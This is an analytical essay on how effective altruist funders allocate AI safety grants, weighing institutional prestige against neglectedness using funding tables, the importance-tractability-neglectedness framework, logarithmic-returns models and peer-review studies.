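# Prestige and neglectedness in effective altruist funding for AI safety

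## The funders, the money and the two considerations

Funders connected with effective altruism pay for most of the philanthropic work on AI safety, and they often have to choose between prestigious institutions and little-known projects. Suppose a grantmaker, a person who investigates and recommends grants, has $1 million left for the year and two proposals. One is from a university centre whose director is famous in machine learning and advises governments. The other is from two researchers in Brno with a draft paper and no employer. The centre will almost certainly do competent work, but it has other donors and would probably do most of that work without the grant. The Brno researchers will take ordinary jobs if they don't get the grant, but their idea may be bad, and hardly anyone has checked it.

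The centre has prestige, meaning that other people think highly of it, whatever its actual effect. The Brno project is neglected, in that it gets few resources from others relative to its size. The grantmaker wants to know the counterfactual impact of each grant, which is the difference between what happens with the money and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that in advance, but prestige and neglectedness are both rough clues to it.

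Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. Campos and Schiff write in their scholarly chapter, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, that a group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems in line with human goals and to prevent them from causing severe harm, up to human extinction. Campos and Schiff separate it from AI ethics, which is more concerned with bias, transparency and power.

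### From donor to grantee

The largest source of money is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a married couple who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. They leave most of the work of finding and evaluating grants to Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. On its *Who We Are* page, Coefficient Giving describes its role for Good Ventures as "outsourced foundation staff".

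Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. A grantmaker finds a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The grantmaker then writes up the case, and senior staff decide whether to give "conditional approval". Coefficient sends a formal recommendation only after that approval, and the body that will pay does its own legal checks and makes its own decision. The process can be much faster. In the September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking describes a $10 million grant that staff approved 12 days after the first conversation.

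A recommendation from Coefficient is not yet a grant from Good Ventures, because the company that employs Coefficient's grantmakers generally pays out nothing itself and Good Ventures is a separate legal body. In practice, the two organizations are closely connected. Tuna and Moskovitz hold two of the three seats on Good Ventures' board, alongside an investment adviser, Divesh Makan, according to Good Ventures' *Governance*. They also hold two of the four seats on the board of Coefficient's operating company, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

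Over 99.5% of grants that get conditional approval receive the money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The second decision is therefore nearly a formality for grants that reach it. But the rate covers only the grants Coefficient chose to put forward. A sensible grantmaker stops proposing work that a donor has made clear it doesn't want to fund, and the rate doesn't count those refusals. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient funds, warns that donors can override grantmakers and mentions that Good Ventures stopped funding some of Coefficient's sub-causes.

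When Good Ventures is the wrong donor for a proposal, Coefficient can take it to someone else. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. Some of these donors pay into shared funds, and others choose from a list of vetted grants they receive every month, quarter or year.

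Smaller funders divide the work differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn set up in 2019, asks part-time evaluators to judge applications and uses an algorithm to combine their views. Manifund, an online platform, gives independent individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgment, a practice called regranting.

### Who gives how much

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, is the fullest public tally. The table uses its figures for the main funders. Each average is 2025 giving divided by the number of grants.

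| Funder | 2025 giving | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected 2026 giving | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.76M | $1B | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy, adviser to large donors | $60M | no figure | | $200M | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $390,000 | $64M | Results of its main round |
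| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | no figure | | $100M | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | no figure | | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences, foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $41,000 | $8M | Projection from ten months |
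| Long-Term Future Fund, replaced in August 2026 by the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $58,000 | $4M | Money left when the old fund closed |
| OpenAI Foundation, nonprofit part-owner of OpenAI | $0 | 0 | | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | no figure | no figure | | $100M | A target in a job posting |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round | $0 | 0 | | $45M | Its forecast for the first round |
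| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | about $0 | very few | | $11M | Projection from ten months |

By these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 total. That share is rough because the same dollar can be counted twice when one funder gives through another. The table also lists Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, which are outside effective altruism.

Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of two lists in its public database, $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million in 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The two figures cover different sets of grants, and the lists keep changing as staff add and re-date grants, so the total can't be stated much more precisely than "between $350 million and $410 million".

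The $1 billion for 2026 is a forecast, though by now a fairly safe one. Early in the year, Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* gave the same sum for AI and biosecurity together. By September, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI and counted biosecurity separately.

Longview's figures are much less certain. For 2025 Longview reported over $50 million, a staff member later wrote over $60 million, and a job posting listed over $75 million for all its causes. For 2026, an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from July, doubled Longview's half-year growth to get roughly $350 million, while Manifund now uses $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is even less certain. It is an extrapolation from $130 million in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising, and by November the foundation had published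 no list of recipients.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the firmest figures, since its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the 2025 round at $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown by recipient, puts the AI share at about 86%. In the 2026 round, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder and supplied $29 million of the $63 million, so some of Moskovitz's money now reaches the field without passing through Coefficient.

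Coefficient Giving's average grant is about 43 times the average amount given to a Manifund project. A project may have several donors, so individual Manifund gifts are smaller still. Coefficient's average probably overstates its usual grant, because its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million and a few very large ones pull the mean up. The public list is also incomplete. Coefficient reports making more than 200 grants in 2025 for technical safety alone, which exceeds the 189 grants listed in the database for its whole AI fund. Those technical grants totaled $157 million, an average of under $800,000.

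At the other end, BlueDot's 1,181 "rapid grants" average just under $3,000. An obscure project is likely to get funding from a small funder first, and sometimes from a big one later. In August 2023 four people on Manifund's platform gave $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the new alignment organisation that received Coefficient's $160 million.

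### Two considerations, four combinations

Prestige is how highly people regard a piece of work, and neglectedness is how little others spend on it. Prestigious work tends to attract money, which makes it less neglected, but work can also be both prestigious and neglected, or neither.

| | Well funded | Thinly funded |
|---|---|---|
| **Prominent** | Alignment research under eminent scientists, such as Resolution | Public campaigning against building superintelligence |
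| **Little known** | Behind-the-scenes work on AI policy and governance | Research on corrigibility by individuals |

Resolution is the easy case. Geoffrey Irving, a well-known alignment researcher, leads it, and it has the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made. The 12-day grant of $10 million is a similar case. It will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

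Policy organisations are little known but well funded, the opposite of the campaigners. Few people outside Washington or Brussels could name one that designs ways to verify an AI treaty or drafts rules for testing models. Coefficient's governance and policy team, which funds such work, directed over $140 million in 2025.

By contrast, mass campaigning has never received most of the money, even though Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence may be the field's best-known sentence. Campos and Schiff call the sector an elite-led project and contrast it with climate change and animal welfare, which activists framed early on as social problems. Campaigning is the least certain entry in the table, because the large funders publish no total for it. Its prestige also depends on the audience, since a campaigner whom every journalist knows may have little standing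 with the officials or company scientists whose opinion a funder cares about.

The figures for the last cell come from a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down without resistance. According to Manifund, the fund received more than 100 applications in its first round and gave a total of $132,000 to eight of them.

How neglected a project seems also depends on how narrowly one defines the field. Longview named US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority in the same year that Coefficient's policy team directed its $140 million. These can be consistent, since advocacy is only one part of policy work and the need may be larger than the budget.

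Whether a cause counts as neglected also depends on the definition. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) defined neglectedness as the amount of philanthropic resources a cause already attracts. The definition on its home page is broader: whether a cause receives "adequate attention and resources" from anyone. A line of research that AI companies fund heavily and foundations ignore is neglected under the narrower definition but may not be under the broader one. The broader definition fits the idea of counterfactual impact better, because the outcome is the same no matter who would otherwise have paid for the work.

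A gap in an organisation's budget does not prove neglect either. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's policy team, lists several reasons why good groups still have gaps. A group may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient. The extra spending may do some good but fall below the funding bar, the lowest expected impact per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Coefficient's staff may also not have had time to consider the grant. Lack of staff time is plainly neglect, but if the spending falls below the bar, somebody has considered it and thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

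Projects also move around the table. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. It had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. The programme became MATS, which now takes around 100 people per cohort and admits 4 to 7% of applicants. A place at MATS is a credential that employers notice, and early grants to a then-unknown group helped to create it.

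Prestige can affect a funder's decision in three ways. It can serve as evidence of quality when a grantmaker cannot judge the work directly and relies on the opinion of people who can. It can also bring influence, because ministers and company executives listen to some names and ignore others. Finally, a funder may want to protect its own prestige, since a grant ties its reputation to what the grantee later says and does.

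## The argument for funding what others neglect

Effective altruists usually justify preferring neglected work with a framework that compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours later gave it a numerical form. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* expresses each factor as a fraction, and calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

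| Factor | Fraction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ share of the problem solved | How much better would the world be without this problem? |
| Tractability | share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources | How much of the problem would a doubling of resources solve? |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | How much does a dollar add, relative to what others already spend? |

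Multiplying the three fractions cancels out the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Donors want to know this figure but can rarely estimate it directly.

Because the terms cancel, the formula is true of every problem, crowded or not, so it can't by itself favour neglected ones. *Against neglectedness* jokes that the equation would still hold with the number of dragons in Westeros in both the numerator and the denominator. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, makes the related point that under such exact definitions the product is expected value and the factors are no longer rules of thumb. The formula helps only if its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Neglectedness often is easier, since it depends only on current spending. But favouring neglected work also requires the claim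 that doubling the money in a small field solves about as much of its problem as doubling the money in a large field.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields made up of many separate problems. If R is the amount of money in the field and B is the benefit so far, then

B = a × ln(R) + c

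where c is a constant and a is larger for more important and more tractable fields. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

dB/dR = a / R

A field with twice the money therefore gets half as much good from its next dollar. Doubling funding from R to 2R adds a × ln(2) whatever R is, which is the claim the argument depends on. Apart from the choice of units, a is importance times tractability, and 1/R is neglectedness.

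In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect such a curve. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $100,000 each, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, all equally valuable to solve. People solve the cheap ones first. The first ten cost $1 million in total, the next ten $10 million and the last ten $100 million, but each group does the same amount of good. The model holds only if difficulty varies by several factors of ten and no single discovery matters far more than the rest.

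Logarithmic returns fit the evidence from established fields reasonably well. Cotton-Barratt's examples include new drugs in the US, where approvals have risen roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially, though he accepts that other causes may contribute. For young fields he cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress, but if the square root holds for AI safety, which is a new field, returns there fall more slowly than a logarithm would imply.

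### Two areas, $100 million and $5 million

Suppose two areas are equally important and tractable, but one receives $100 million a year and the other receives $5 million. Under logarithmic returns, the good done by the next dollar is inversely proportional to the funding an area already has, so that dollar does 20 times as much good in the smaller area.

That ratio falls as the money arrives. If each doubling of funding solves 1% of either problem, an extra $1 million solves about 0.26% of the small area's problem and 0.014% of the large area's, a ratio of 18. If progress is instead proportional to the square root of funding, with the same multiplier in both areas, the ratio for the next dollar is only about 4.5.

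By 80,000 Hours' standards, a 20-fold advantage in neglectedness alone also wouldn't settle which area ranks higher. The organization scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, so the small area leads by 2.6 points. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking when the gap is four points or more, and treats a gap of three or less as more of a close call.

Now suppose the small area is only a tenth as tractable. The next dollar spent there still does twice as much good as one spent on the large area, but the advantage disappears once the small area's spending reaches $10 million. Someone with $1 million to give should still choose the small area. Someone with $50 million should put about $9 million into it and $41 million into the large one, because the last dollar then does equal good in both.

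Work on a very neglected cause can also be hard to start. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), Saulius Šimčikas writes that he had seen the near absence of work on issues such as baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes as a point in their favour, but came to see that it was also a disadvantage. A new organisation would have nobody to learn from, all its staff would be beginners, and its fundraisers would have to explain a problem that donors had never heard of. The formula also fails for an area with no money at all, because any gift is an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to every problem unless a thorough search finds otherwise.

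Suppose the small area needs $10 million before it achieves anything, and that returns are logarithmic from there. It has $5 million, so a $1 million grant does no good unless other money follows. But a $20 million grant pays the remaining set-up cost and does about five times as much good as it would in the large area. The small area becomes the better choice once the grant exceeds roughly $5.6 million. A comment on Šimčikas's essay suggests measuring neglectedness for the amount one is prepared to invest, which would give the right answer in this example. Šimčikas calls set-up costs a minor argument against funding neglected areas, and one that the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh.

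The argument is hardest to apply to work that does no good until it is complete. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems" and gives vaccines as an example, along with AI safety research if any flaw in the finished system would still be disastrous. If the $100 million and $5 million are all the money ever spent on two such problems, and each costs $200 million to solve, the crowded problem needs another $100 million and the neglected one another $195 million. Each remaining dollar then does almost twice as much good on the crowded problem.

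This reversal depends on knowing the total cost, which nobody does for open research problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that for a single problem of unknown difficulty, *expected* returns are again roughly logarithmic. If the cost is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion, each further dollar is less likely than the last to solve the problem. With $10 billion as the highest possible cost, the next dollar is about 12 times as likely to finish the neglected problem as the crowded one, so uncertainty restores most of the original advantage. Whether neglect is an advantage probably varies between AI safety projects. A complete proof that a system is safe may be worth little when half finished, but a test that catches one dangerous behaviour is useful straight away.

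### Four premises

The general argument for funding neglected work has four premises: returns diminish as funding grows, other funders have not already evened out returns between areas, the area lacks money for some reason other than low value, and a new grant adds to what others would have given instead of replacing it.

The usual objection to assuming diminishing returns is that many efforts have increasing returns at first. A comment on *A cause can be too neglected* quotes Oesterheld, who attributes these to learning, economies of scale and specialisation, among other things. Oesterheld also argues that returns curves differ in scale and shape, so the amount already spent is not a simple guide to the value of the next dollar. For instance, creating a robust system of global governance involves far more work than eliminating one tropical disease, so its cheap opportunities should last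 much longer.

Political campaigns may be an exception for another reason. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) argues that support for a cause can attract more support, as each extra protester makes a demonstration harder to ignore. Its main example is the abolition of slavery, an obvious wrong that broad coalitions defeated.

80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are more likely inside a single organisation than across a whole problem area. Returns must also diminish eventually, though a funder can't tell from this whether they have started to do so in a given field. If a programme saved a life for every $100 and its returns never diminished, $1 trillion would save 10 billion lives, more than there are people. Diminishing returns seem a safe assumption for a research area with several established groups, but a much less safe one for public campaigns against superintelligence. The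 small budgets of those campaigns are therefore weak evidence that the next dollar would do an unusual amount of good.

The premise about other funders is weaker. If all other donors shared your values, knew what you know and put each dollar where it did the most good, they would move money between two areas until the next dollar did equal good in both. If they then spent $100 million on one and $5 million on the other, the larger area would have to be 20 times as promising at any given level of spending, and its size would be no reason to avoid it. Areas with no funding would be worse than either, because the donors would have rejected them.

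Real donors are less careful, and many have different values. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) considers someone who cares ten times as much about animal suffering as the average person. Society stops adding money to the cause when another dollar there seems no better than a dollar spent elsewhere, but this person values that dollar ten times as much. The argument therefore holds even if other donors choose sensibly, as long as their values differ, and 80,000 Hours believes that society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations.

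The argument works better for AI safety as a whole than for choices within it. Governments and ordinary foundations may neglect the field because they care less than effective altruists do about people who will live centuries from now. Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, shares effective altruists' concern for those people. A small donor who finds a project that Coefficient hasn't funded therefore can't attribute the lack of funding to a difference in values, and should find out whether Coefficient has already turned the project down.

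80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which causes an enormous amount of ill health but has few researchers trying to prevent it, partly because many scientists think it's too hard. *ITN 201* (2025), an essay on misuses of the framework, adds that a field can look empty because people tried an approach, failed and dropped it. Even when two projects look equally good, the better-funded one may have backers who know something a new funder doesn't.

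The best reply is to identify a bad reason why others have neglected the work. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other altruists would be expected to solve the problem, and whether a research topic is new or falls between two disciplines, since universities tend to overlook such topics. Work can also lack money because it is hard to explain. A specific reason like these supports a grant much better than a small existing budget does, but it can stop applying. If people ignored AI risk mainly because it seemed remote, their neglect was likely to end as AI improved, which is one reason to redo the calculation for the whole field in 2026.

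Even a good project in a neglected area may not need a particular donor's money. Suppose a $1 million project has an 80% chance of finding another funder. On average, the grant adds only $200,000 to the project, and the other $800,000 in effect goes to whatever the other funder supports instead. Little is lost if that funder has equally good judgment, but most of the grant's value disappears if it spends the freed money badly. This displacement therefore matters most when a donor thinks poorly of what other funders would support instead, which is also when the donor has most reason to look for neglected work. Neglected projects are less likely to have other funders waiting, but a project without a funder today may find one next month.

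### Neglected causes and neglected projects

Some effective altruists would drop neglectedness and ask only how important a problem is and how much progress the next dollar would buy. They complain that "that's not neglected" has become a way to dismiss ideas without examining them. *Against neglectedness* objects to 80,000 Hours treating the US government's $8 billion a year of climate spending as a point against working on climate change. It observes that an entrepreneur wouldn't avoid an industry merely because others were investing heavily in it.

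Coefficient Giving has itself found good opportunities in crowded fields. The world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, so science as a whole is far from neglected. *Hits-Based Giving* describes a series of large grants, starting in 2017, to David Baker's protein design laboratory at the University of Washington. Baker was already a leader in the field, but he had struggled to attract sustained funding for his plan to use machine learning, which was then unproven for protein design. The laboratory later built widely used design tools, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

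Defenders of neglectedness can use the same example. Protein design with machine learning was short of money even though science as a whole was not, and every neglected field is part of some larger field that isn't neglected. On this view, people who dismiss a project because its cause is crowded are judging neglectedness by the larger field instead of the project's own.

The defence is right about Baker, but it makes neglectedness too easy to find. Anyone can define a cause so narrowly that nobody else is working on it. At the extreme, helping one named poor person who receives no aid is a completely neglected "cause", though it does no more good than helping that person's neighbour.

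*ITN 201* describes how people inflate an estimate by measuring importance for a broad problem but counting only a narrow kind of work as spending on it. For example, the first round of the corrigibility fund came to about 1/3,100 of Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025. Combining the importance of all of AI safety with that fund's spending alone would overstate the value of a dollar by a factor of several thousand. Both measures should use the same boundary. If only corrigibility grants count as spending, then only the part of the risk that corrigibility research could remove should count as importance.

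Defining a problem more broadly can also mislead. If the goal of a programme to vaccinate 100 people is widened to include 100,000 more who are almost unreachable in a war zone, the problem's importance rises about 1,000-fold while spending barely changes. By a common rule of thumb, tractability rarely differs between problems by more than 100-fold, so someone who applies it carelessly could conclude that the programme is now at least ten times better, even though the next dollar would still vaccinate the same people.

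These difficulties suggest using neglectedness differently when comparing whole causes than when assessing a single grant. A cause contains too many possible projects to assess one by one, so total spending is a quick clue to how many good ones remain. For a single grant, a grantmaker can ask directly what the team would do with the money, who has tried it before and who else would pay. The answers provide nearly all the information that neglectedness was a proxy for, so giving the project extra credit for being neglected would count the same advantage twice.

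At the project level, differences between people can also outweigh differences in spending. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. A funder who chose a median team in the small area over an outstanding one in the large area could therefore easily lose all of a 20-fold advantage from neglect.

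### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Open Philanthropy published *Hits-based giving*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, on how a funder could make a practice of backing unpopular ideas. He compared a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with another that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder interested in expected value should value them equally. Karnofsky was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and he suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does.

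One of Karnofsky's examples is the contraceptive pill. According to a history he cites, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on it. Governments and other donors stayed away because contraception was so controversial, which had little to do with whether the research would work. Another example is the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Karnofsky acknowledged that such stories may suffer from survivorship bias, because few people write histories of failures. He thought the bias was limited, because the donors in his examples would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists even before their successes.

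Good evidence is expensive, so an idea that has plenty of it has usually had funders already. Ideas that experts and the public like also tend to find funders. A donor who insists on strong evidence, expert agreement and an absence of controversy will therefore keep choosing work that others have already funded. Karnofsky concluded that Open Philanthropy should require none of these, although he would take it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with an idea. He also didn't want staff to reject a grant because it would be hard to defend in public.

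Most ideas that nobody will fund are probably bad, and Karnofsky warned that a funder who backs whatever seems exciting and unsupported will end up with projects that others turned down for good reasons. He also advised hesitating over work that looks like a natural fit for another funder, who may have already declined it or be about to fund it. He relied on knowledge to avoid these mistakes. In his ideal case, a trusted specialist proposes an idea that sounds strange at first, then has thoughtful answers to every objection Karnofsky raises. He wanted few people to make each decision, because a committee tends to settle on grants that all its members can defend.

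The approach relies heavily on that specialist, and it takes a long time to learn whether the trust was justified. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, 20 grants will all fail about 12% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they will all fail about 36% of the time. Twenty failures therefore can't reliably distinguish a good judge of risky projects from one half as good.

Whether an idea is unpopular also depends on whose opinion is considered. Karnofsky expected some proposals to have strong support among his friends and little outside their circle, and he thought refusing them all would mean giving up too much. He proposed disclosing relationships to decision-makers and actively looking for opposing views. Still, a project can be unpopular in the wider world but fashionable among the people a grantmaker sees every week, so funding it may take very little independence of mind even if it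 looks bold to outsiders.

Hits-based giving also fits awkwardly with the logarithmic model, which assumes that no single discovery is far more valuable than the others. The two are compatible if the logarithm describes expected returns, as it can for a problem of unknown difficulty. But in that case, a funder can use a field's total spending to estimate only the value of its average opportunity. If a few projects do most of the good, the choice between projects can matter far more than that average.

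Coefficient now describes its method more cautiously. It still calls risky opportunities "structurally neglected", but adds that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. Alongside its successes, it lists disappointments. Its funding for gene drives against malaria has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic preparedness money that its grantees campaigned for was never authorised. Coefficient now asks for clear goals and outputs that it can recognise, and looks for people with strong track records because it has found that past performance predicts future results. Baker easily met that last requirement in 2017, but two unknown researchers with a draft paper would not, however neglected their idea was.

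## Prestige as evidence of quality

The case for backing people with strong track records also applies to prestige in general. Good work tends to earn people some prestige. Checking someone's prestige takes minutes, so a funder short of time can use it to guess which proposals are good.

Suppose a fund receives 100 proposals, of which 20 are good. Well-known teams wrote 12 of the good ones and 16 of the bad ones. A proposal from a well-known team then has a 43% chance of being good, compared with 11% for one from an unknown team. A grantmaker who reads only the 28 proposals from well-known teams does about a quarter of the work and still sees 60% of the good ones.

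The value of this shortcut also depends on whether other funders would support the same teams. If three-quarters of the good well-known teams would find money elsewhere, but only a quarter of the good unknown ones would, nine of the 100 proposals are both good and dependent on this fund. Unknown teams wrote six of those nine. The grantmaker's shortcut therefore finds most of the good proposals but misses two-thirds of those where the grant would make a difference.

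### Track record and affiliation

How well prestige indicates quality also depends on where it came from. A track record of papers, software or building a research group is direct evidence, because a grantmaker can read the papers, for example, and judge whether they are good. An affiliation, such as a post at Oxford, is indirect evidence that a hiring committee once thought well of the person, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Fame can be even less direct, because ten people who admire a researcher may all be repeating one person's opinion.

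Jacob Tsimerman's Fields Medal rewards real work, but in mathematics, so it is excellent evidence of his mathematical ability and weaker evidence that an institute he sets up will make AI safer.

Second-hand evidence such as prestige is most useful before anyone has examined the proposal. Once a grantmaker has read a draft and checked its argument, the author's university should matter only if the people who hired the author knew something that the grantmaker can't learn from the draft.

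### Do expert scores predict results?

AI safety grants have few measured outcomes, so the best tests come from other sciences. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to score applications and generally funds them in order of score. Economists compared the scores of 137,215 grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers that later acknowledged those grants. Among grants from the same field and year, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points out of 100) was associated with 20% fewer citations.

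Part of that gap reflected the applicants' track records. It fell to 15% among applicants with similar publications and citations, and stayed there when the economists also controlled for career stage, earlier grants and the rank of the applicant's institution. Track records therefore predicted results, but reviewers learned something more by reading the proposals. The comparison doesn't directly test how well a famous university predicts good work, but it suggests that the reviewers didn't succeed merely by favouring famous universities.

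In 2016 Fang, Bowen and Casadevall drew a much bleaker conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better (lower is better), because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications and let NIH choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities.

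Both results can be true. The average grant in the full data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15% difference in averages is very small compared with the variation between grants. A funder that makes thousands of grants gains from a small average advantage, but one choosing between two strong applications learns very little from their scores. The reanalysis also understates how well reviewers predict success across all applications, because any predictor does worse once the weakest candidates are removed.

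NIH staff sometimes fund an application despite a poor score. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, and these did better than expected from their scores. This modestly supports letting a well-informed grantmaker overrule a panel, which Karnofsky wanted hits-based giving to allow.

### What a famous name adds

Those data come from reviewers who knew who the applicants were. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) was designed to isolate the effect of a name, and invited 3,299 researchers to review a finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had written the finance paper and were also among the experimenters. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name. The table covers the 313 reviewers who agreed to take part before seeing any name.

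| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% | 25% | 10% |

Someone who knows only that a Nobel laureate wrote a paper is right to expect more of it. But these reviewers had the whole manuscript, and Smith's name also raised their ratings on questions they could answer by reading it, such as whether the data supported the conclusions. A grantmaker who knows who wrote a proposal may therefore count the name twice, first as a reason to expect good work and then by reading the proposal more generously.

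The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame. Huber and colleagues also found that reviewers were less harsh if they knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it. The difference between their judgments and those of reviewers who weren't told the author was no longer statistically significant, though reviewers who knew from the start that the paper was Smith's still judged it more favorably than those who weren't told.

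A university's name seems to matter less than a laureate's. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and found that varying the authors' countries and universities had little effect on the ratings.

Results from computer science, the discipline closest to technical AI safety, are less reassuring. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the evidence, describes a computing conference where only some reviewers could see authors' names and affiliations. Those reviewers were significantly more likely than the others to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share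 of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. This second result is weaker evidence because conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

Grant applications may be less sensitive to names than papers are. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, NIH applications from White scientists scored worse when reviewers couldn't see who had written them, while scores for Black scientists didn't change. In matched applications, the gap between the groups fell from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, a far smaller shift than the one Smith's name produced. White applicants' scores may have dropped because redaction removed a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person improves judgments of their work, or because they had written their proposals in ways that depended on reviewers knowing who they were.

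### How luck becomes standing

Prestige is also poor evidence of quality if people acquire it by luck and then keep it. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of recognition to go to those who already have it. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) tests for this effect among recent PhDs who had applied for a Dutch grant of €250,000, comparing those who finished just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups had nearly identical scores, so chance largely decided who won.

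Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more in funding on average, excluding the first grant. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). But winning produced no visible increase in publications or citations.

Some of the gap arose because only 40% of losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. Among those who applied, about 44% of winners and 25% of losers succeeded. Bol and colleagues think the first award may have impressed reviewers, but they also note that the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

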